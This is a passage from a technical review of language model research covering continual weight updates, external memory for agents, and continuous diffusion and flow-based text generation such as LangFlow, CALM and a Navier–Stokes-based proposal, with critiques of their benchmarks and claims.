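A model could instead keep its new weights from one conversation to the next. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned before. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. To test the model, they asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

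After being trained on twenty facts one after another, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if the training had repeated the same statement of each fact, and 46% if it had used 24 varied examples per fact. The original model answered 91% correctly with the relevant fact in its prompt, but its answers were marked more leniently.

Whether the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught later facts, and little on how they taught the fact itself. After ten more facts, the model correctly answered 44–48% of questions about the original fact if the later training used varied examples, and 8–9% if it used repeated statements. The forgotten facts were not completely lost. Among facts taught by repetition on which the model now failed every question, the typical statement kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained from training.

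Hope's networks address forgetting by updating at different speeds, so a slow network may still hold what a fast one has lost. In one test, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from texts in their context. An ordinary model lost most of its ability to translate them. A version with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well as the ordinary model had when it learned each language separately. Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting is not "solved", because a network of limited capacity has to discard some old information to make room for new information.

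Updates can also make a model unstable. Tandon and colleagues found that learning from one token at a time could make the updates grow out of control, and that updating attention layers destabilized training. They also added a second feed-forward network to each updated layer and froze it, to preserve what the model learned in its original training.

Storing and running separate weights for each user is another obstacle. Tandon and colleagues' model updates 88 million of its 760 million parameters, or about 12%. The same share of MiniMax M2.7 would be 27 billion parameters, which would take up 53 GB per user at two bytes each. That equals the size of the model's KV cache for about 210,000 tokens, slightly more than its context window. Servers normally keep decoding affordable by processing requests from different users in one pass, which they couldn't do for the updated layers.

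A changing model is also hard to check. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is "loss of certification", not the processor time it takes. After a release, developers and customers collect benchmark results, reports from testers who tried to make the model misbehave, and sometimes approval from outside bodies. All of these apply to one set of weights. If each user's copy changes daily, nobody has tested the version any user is talking to.

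### Memory outside the model

Current agents mostly avoid these problems by keeping the weights fixed and writing notes to a file or database. The program then puts the relevant notes into a later context. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), such systems typically choose notes by similarity. The software turns the question and each note into vectors, and selects the notes whose vectors are closest to the question's. *Learning on the Job* (2026) applies external memory to agents that learn from feedback on their work while their weights stay fixed.

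External notes don't overwrite one another unless the agent edits them, and people can read, correct or delete them. The model can also reason flexibly about the facts in a note once it is in the context. But notes take up room there, and a search can miss one that matters. Skills that are hard to put into words are also hard to store as notes. Fixed weights don't fully solve the problem of checking how an agent will behave, since a bad note can change its behaviour without changing the model that was tested.

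There is no public evidence that any deployed frontier model updates its weights from its users' conversations as they happen. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the provider updates the model centrally every few weeks or months. Some developers don't publish their architectures, so their models could contain a temporary memory like the one in Titans without outsiders knowing.

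Some released models already do a limited form of learning during use. Tandon and colleagues note that earlier work showed DeltaNet is equivalent to test-time training with a single matrix as its memory. Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid use a gated version of DeltaNet, so they learn as they read, but they start again from the same weights with every new context.

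## Generating text by continuous dynamics instead of token by token

Besides criticizing fixed weights, Kiruluta objects that a transformer "collapses uncertainty at every step" by committing to one token at a time. Kiruluta proposes instead a continuous field that evolves until the whole text is finished. The objection is wrong about the probabilities of texts, but partly right about what a model can do in a single run.

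### Whether sampling loses uncertainty

Suppose a prompt asks for a city, and the right probabilities are 0.4 for "New York", 0.1 for "New Delhi" and 0.5 for "Los Angeles". If each word is one token, a model has to pick "New" with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, then "York" with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 or "Delhi" with probability 0.2. It therefore produces "New York" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and "New Delhi" with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as if it drew whole names from a list.

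This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for texts of any length:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Kiruluta accepts that this formula defines a valid distribution. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* that picking tokens in sequence causes no error by itself if each choice can depend on all the earlier ones. In their example of a case where it can't, a text begins with 0 or 1, continues with a row of separators, and ends by repeating its first symbol. A generator with access to only the previous token, a separator, gets the last symbol wrong at least half the time, whereas a transformer can look up the first symbol.

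Within a single run, a token-by-token model commits to each token it picks. Once it has picked "New", it can't end in "Los Angeles". This is harmless in a list of cities, but in a long text an early choice may leave the model with no good continuation thousands of tokens later. The model can write a correction, but it can't remove the earlier text. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) gives the example of asking a model how many words its answer contains. Unless the model writes a draft first, it has to state the number before it has written the rest of the answer.

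Developers also often change the probabilities during sampling. Setting β = 2 squares each token's probability and rescales the results, which makes likely tokens likelier. "New" and "Los" stay at 0.5 each, and "York" rises to 0.94 after "New", so "New York" gets 0.47 and "Los Angeles" 0.50. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole names would give 0.38 and 0.60. The token-by-token method gives "New York" a higher probability because it adjusts the probability of "New" without accounting for how that probability is split between two cities.

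A model that commits to one token may have considered more than that token. Wyatt and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT-J-6B, in which a single internal vector from the middle layers was enough to predict two or three tokens ahead. Dubois cites a 2025 study that found information about the whole coming response in a model's internal vectors, and concludes that tokens are a language model's interface, not its representation of the world.

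### Removing noise from a whole text at once

A continuous diffusion language model gives every position in a text a vector, and adjusts all the vectors together until each one matches a token. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LangFlow*, describe a typical design. In training, the program replaces the tokens of a real text with their embeddings e and mixes in random noise ε:

$$z=\alpha e+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha^2+\sigma^2=1$$

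At σ = 0 the text is clean, and at σ = 1 only noise is left. The network receives the noisy vectors and the noise level, and learns to give a high probability to the original token at every position. Generation runs in the other direction:

1. Fill every position with random numbers.
2. Let the network estimate the probability of each token at each position.
3. Average the token embeddings at each position, weighted by these probabilities. If "New" and "Los" each have 0.5, the average lies halfway between them.
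4. Move every vector a small step towards its average, lower the noise level, and repeat from step 2. The network also receives its previous averages as an extra input.
5. After the last step, pick the most probable token at each position.

If the second position starts to shift towards "York", the first can shift towards "New", and neither is final until the end. A model that writes from left to right can't adjust its earlier tokens. But each run still ends in one text, and because LangFlow's standard sampler adds no randomness along the way, the starting noise determines which one.

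Text also behaved differently from images under noise. On a noise schedule of the kind used for images, the network could already identify the tokens over the last four fifths of the process, so it learned almost nothing from those steps. Chen, Liang and colleagues attribute this to tokens being isolated points, which remain distinguishable under heavy noise. Concentrating the steps on the noisiest levels lowered one score for the generated text from about 1,000 to 154 (lower is better).

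Some designs lie between the two approaches. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes a model that generates text from left to right but keeps the last few positions as vectors, refining them for several steps before turning them into tokens.

### Results against autoregressive models

Autoregressive models generate one token after another, and researchers usually compare them by perplexity. A perplexity of 17.5 on real text means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 17.5 equally likely tokens. For a continuous diffusion model, researchers can generally calculate only an upper bound on perplexity, so they often also report generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the model's own output is to a second model, usually GPT-2 Large.

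Chen, Liang and colleagues trained a LangFlow model with 130 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The table compares it with an autoregressive transformer and with MDLM, a diffusion model that fills in hidden tokens instead of refining continuous vectors. All the texts are 1,024 tokens long.

| Model | Perplexity on real text | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | 17.5 | 35.9 |
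| LangFlow, standard sampler | at most 24.6 | 36.5 |
| LangFlow, with noise added during generation | at most 32.2 | 23.8 |
| MDLM | at most 23.2 | 104.9 |

LangFlow matched the autoregressive model on generated text, but its bound on real text is looser. Accounting for how each prediction feeds into the next raises the bound for the standard sampler from 24.6 to 33.3. On a set of shorter texts, the autoregressive model was better on both measures, with a generative perplexity of 66.7 against LangFlow's 92.3. LangFlow's bound was lower on four of seven other collections that neither model had trained on.

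Generative perplexity is also easy to misread. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) shows that the score can fall because the output is closer to real text or because it is less varied. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) notes that highly repetitive text can score well. Many researchers therefore add a measure of word variety within each sample, but this doesn't fix the problem. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that for any finite collection of texts of equal length, some mixture of at most three of them has exactly the same values on both measures as the whole collection, so a model that could write only three texts could match one that writes millions.

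In *Designing Transformers for Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved the network inside such models and reached generative perplexities of 21.72 and 11.33, far below the autoregressive model's 35.9. The variety of words fell as the scores improved. The printed sample from the model that scored 11.33 is a rambling speech that repeats "While representing our country" four times in a few paragraphs. Luo and colleagues warn that a lower score is not by itself evidence of better text. Their most reliable result compares two networks under the same training schedule. The new design lowered the score from 64.26 to 53.66 with 128 steps and hardly changed the variety of words.

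Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem. On 2,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, LangFlow solved up to 76.0%, and three other diffusion or flow models solved 48% to 52%. Each Sudoku cell constrains others, so the task suits models that can revise their guesses. The test did not include an autoregressive model for comparison.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues compared LangFlow with a faster generator that runs a transformer once for the whole text and then picks tokens with a small recurrent network. The faster generator did better on texts of 16 tokens, and LangFlow did better at 128 and 1,024. Giving LangFlow more steps without retraining improved its text at 16 and 128 tokens, which shows that repeated revision has some value. The faster generator is much weaker than an ordinary autoregressive model, which runs its whole network for every token.

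Most of these models are small, although *Large Flow Language Models* (2026) cites work that scaled continuous denoising to 8 billion parameters. *TextLDM* (2026) reports that its diffusion model matched or outperformed GPT-2 models of similar or larger size on two collections of short texts, measured by word overlap with reference texts.

Most of these models still use a transformer, so their attention computation still grows quadratically with length. LangFlow and the design by Luo and colleagues let every position attend to every other, so each step scores N² pairs for N tokens. To write 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps, such a model scores about 2,000 times as many pairs per head as an autoregressive model with a KV cache. With 128 steps, it scores about 250 times as many, but it needs only 128 sequential passes instead of 1,024 because each pass handles all positions in parallel. Luo and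 colleagues do not claim that their design is faster.

### One vector for four tokens

For efficiency, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, keep the left-to-right order but predict a vector that stands for several tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 32,768 entries carries 15 bits, so a vocabulary with an entry for every group of four tokens would need 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, entries. A vector can carry the same information in a modest number of dimensions.

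The CALM model has three parts. A small network called an autoencoder compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and can restore them with more than 99.9% accuracy. A transformer reads the text so far. A third network then turns the transformer's output and some random numbers into the next vector, in one step. During training, this network produces eight candidates for each vector. The training objective favours candidates that lie close to the true vector but far from one another, so that the model doesn't learn to give the same answer every time.

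A vector of ten numbers is enough to restore four tokens, but when the vectors are packed that tightly, a tiny error in a predicted vector can produce unrelated words. Shao and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder with noise, which forces it to leave room around the vector for each group of tokens. CALM also turns each vector back into tokens before the transformer reads it, because performance dropped noticeably when the transformer read the vectors directly.

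The comparison below uses BrierLM, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a model for matching real continuations and penalises overconfidence. The operation counts include the autoencoder.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Operations per generated token | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 281 million | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10⁸ | 6.05 |
| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁸ | 5.72 |
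| Transformer, large | 849 million | 22.5 × 10²⁰ | 15.0 × 10⁸ | 8.98 |
| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 × 10²⁰ | 9.4 × 10⁸ | 8.53 |

CALM scores slightly lower than an ordinary transformer but uses considerably less computation. The saving comes from grouping several tokens into one vector. When Shao and colleagues used one vector per token, CALM needed more computation than the transformer and scored lower, so continuous prediction was itself a disadvantage. Grouping eight tokens lowered the score more than grouping four.

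CALM still commits to its output as it goes, but four tokens at a time. It has no list of probabilities to adjust, so it sharpens its choices by sampling repeatedly. To get the effect of β = 2, it draws two groups of tokens and keeps the result only if they match. If each city name were one group, this would give "New York" a probability of 0.38 and "Los Angeles" 0.60, the target values that token-by-token sharpening did not produce.

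### Text as a flowing field

Kiruluta's Spectral Generative Flow Models go further and also drop attention. The text becomes a field u(x, t), with a list of numbers at each position x and each moment t of the generation process. The field changes according to

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+P\left[(u\cdot\nabla)u\right]=\nu\nabla^2u+f(u)+\sigma\xi$$

This is a form of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with random noise added:

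- ∂u/∂t is how fast the field changes at each point.
- (u·∇)u is transport. The flow carries its own contents along, and is supposed to carry context from one part of a text to another.
- ν∇²u is viscosity, which draws each point towards the average of its neighbours.
- f is a neural network, whose weights the model learns from data.
- P is a projection that keeps the field incompressible, so that what flows into a region also flows out of it.
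- ξ is the random noise, and σ sets its strength.

The model stores the field as wavelet coefficients, which separate broad trends from local detail. For example, the values 6, 4, 1 and 3 have an average of 3.5. The average of the first pair is 1.5 above that, and the average of the second pair is 1.5 below. Within the pairs, the first value is 1 above its pair's average and the third is 1 below. The numbers 3.5, 1.5, 1 and −1 are therefore enough to restore the original four. If neighbouring values are similar, most of the detail numbers are close to zero and a model can largely ignore them. Kiruluta expects the coarse coefficients to hold topics and story structure, and the fine ones to hold word choice and syntax.

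| In a transformer | In Kiruluta's proposal |
|---|---|
| Tokens | A continuous field, stored as wavelet coefficients |
| Attention | Transport between neighbouring points, coarse coefficients that span the whole text, and the incompressibility projection |
| Sampling one token at a time | Noise removal across all coefficients, alternating with corrections that push the field back towards the fluid equation |

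The paper reports no experiments and contains no trained model, dataset or benchmark score. Kiruluta writes that the physics term "reduces mode collapse, suppresses hallucination" and does so "empirically", but provides no data to support this. Kiruluta's list of limitations mentions only that large-scale benchmarks are still to come.

According to the theorems in the mathematical appendix, the equation has solutions, and two fields with similar starting points differ by at most a factor that grows exponentially with time. That bound is a weak guarantee of stability because it allows small differences to become very large, and it doesn't measure whether the output is good text. The theorems also assume a region with two or three dimensions in addition to time. A text has only one dimension, and an incompressible flow along a single line must have the same speed everywhere. Kiruluta avoids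 this problem by treating generation time as the second dimension, but it is unclear whether the theorems still apply.

### What the cost estimate leaves out

The claimed computation per sampling step is on the order of N log N for N wavelet coefficients, mainly because the projection has to solve an equation over the whole field. The paper doesn't give the number of steps a text would need. For N = 100,000, N log₂ N is about 1.7 million, while an autoregressive transformer scores about 5 billion pairs per head to write the whole text. If the field needed 1,024 steps, the number LangFlow used, the total would be about 1.7 billion. The advantage would shrink from a factor of 3,000 to three, not counting any difference in the work per operation.

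The estimate also depends on the network that removes the noise. The appendix lists the computation for a "transformer-like" network as scaling as N log N, but attention over all the coefficients would scale as N². The estimate therefore requires a network that works without full attention, and the paper doesn't specify one.

The projection does connect distant parts of the field in a single step, but it connects them the same way regardless of the text. Attention selects by content, which a model needs to do to find a particular fact in a long input. Experiments with another physics-inspired design suggest that this difference matters. *Language as a Wave Phenomenon* (2025) compared models with about 33 million parameters on filling in hidden words in texts of 4,096 tokens. A model that mixed positions mainly with a fixed Fourier transform had a perplexity of 9.87, compared with 5.28 for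 an ordinary transformer. The best model, which combined a wave-based part with a transformer, reached 4.94.

### Whether the fluid analogy is an argument

Kiruluta calls the Navier–Stokes equations a "template" and says that language doesn't obey the laws of fluids, so the analogy is a design idea. The fact that fluids form large coherent patterns through local interactions doesn't show that a model built on the same equations would write coherent text. Kiruluta offers convolutional networks as a precedent. They also began with an assumption about structure, but they became established because nearby pixels are in fact related and the networks performed well in tests.

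Some of the proposed parallels look doubtful even as design ideas. Incompressibility is supposed to keep ideas from appearing or vanishing without cause, but a story can introduce a new character at any point. Kiruluta concedes that not all aspects of language follow conservation-like principles. Viscosity is supposed to suppress invented facts by damping small fluctuations. But "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is no rougher than the same sentence with "Canberra", and the word "not" is a small detail that reverses the meaning of most sentences.

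The field also has to be converted back into words, a step that other continuous models treat as a central problem. LangFlow is trained directly to predict the right token, and *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) proves that an ideal flow of this kind ends exactly on token embeddings, with each text as likely as in the training data. Real models fall short of this ideal. In tests of one continuous model, *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) found that the decoder recovered most tokens when the vectors contained little noise, but that recovery collapsed over a fairly narrow range of noise levels as the noise increased.

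Kiruluta's paper describes the conversion of the final field into words only as a learned projection onto the vocabulary. The output is therefore still a sequence of tokens from a finite list, which is the discreteness the proposal was meant to avoid. The training objective has terms for removing noise, obeying the fluid equation and matching the prompt and other conditions, but none measures whether the output words are correct. Viscosity may make the conversion harder because it makes neighbouring points in the field more alike, while neighbouring words such as "New" and "York" need clearly different vectors.
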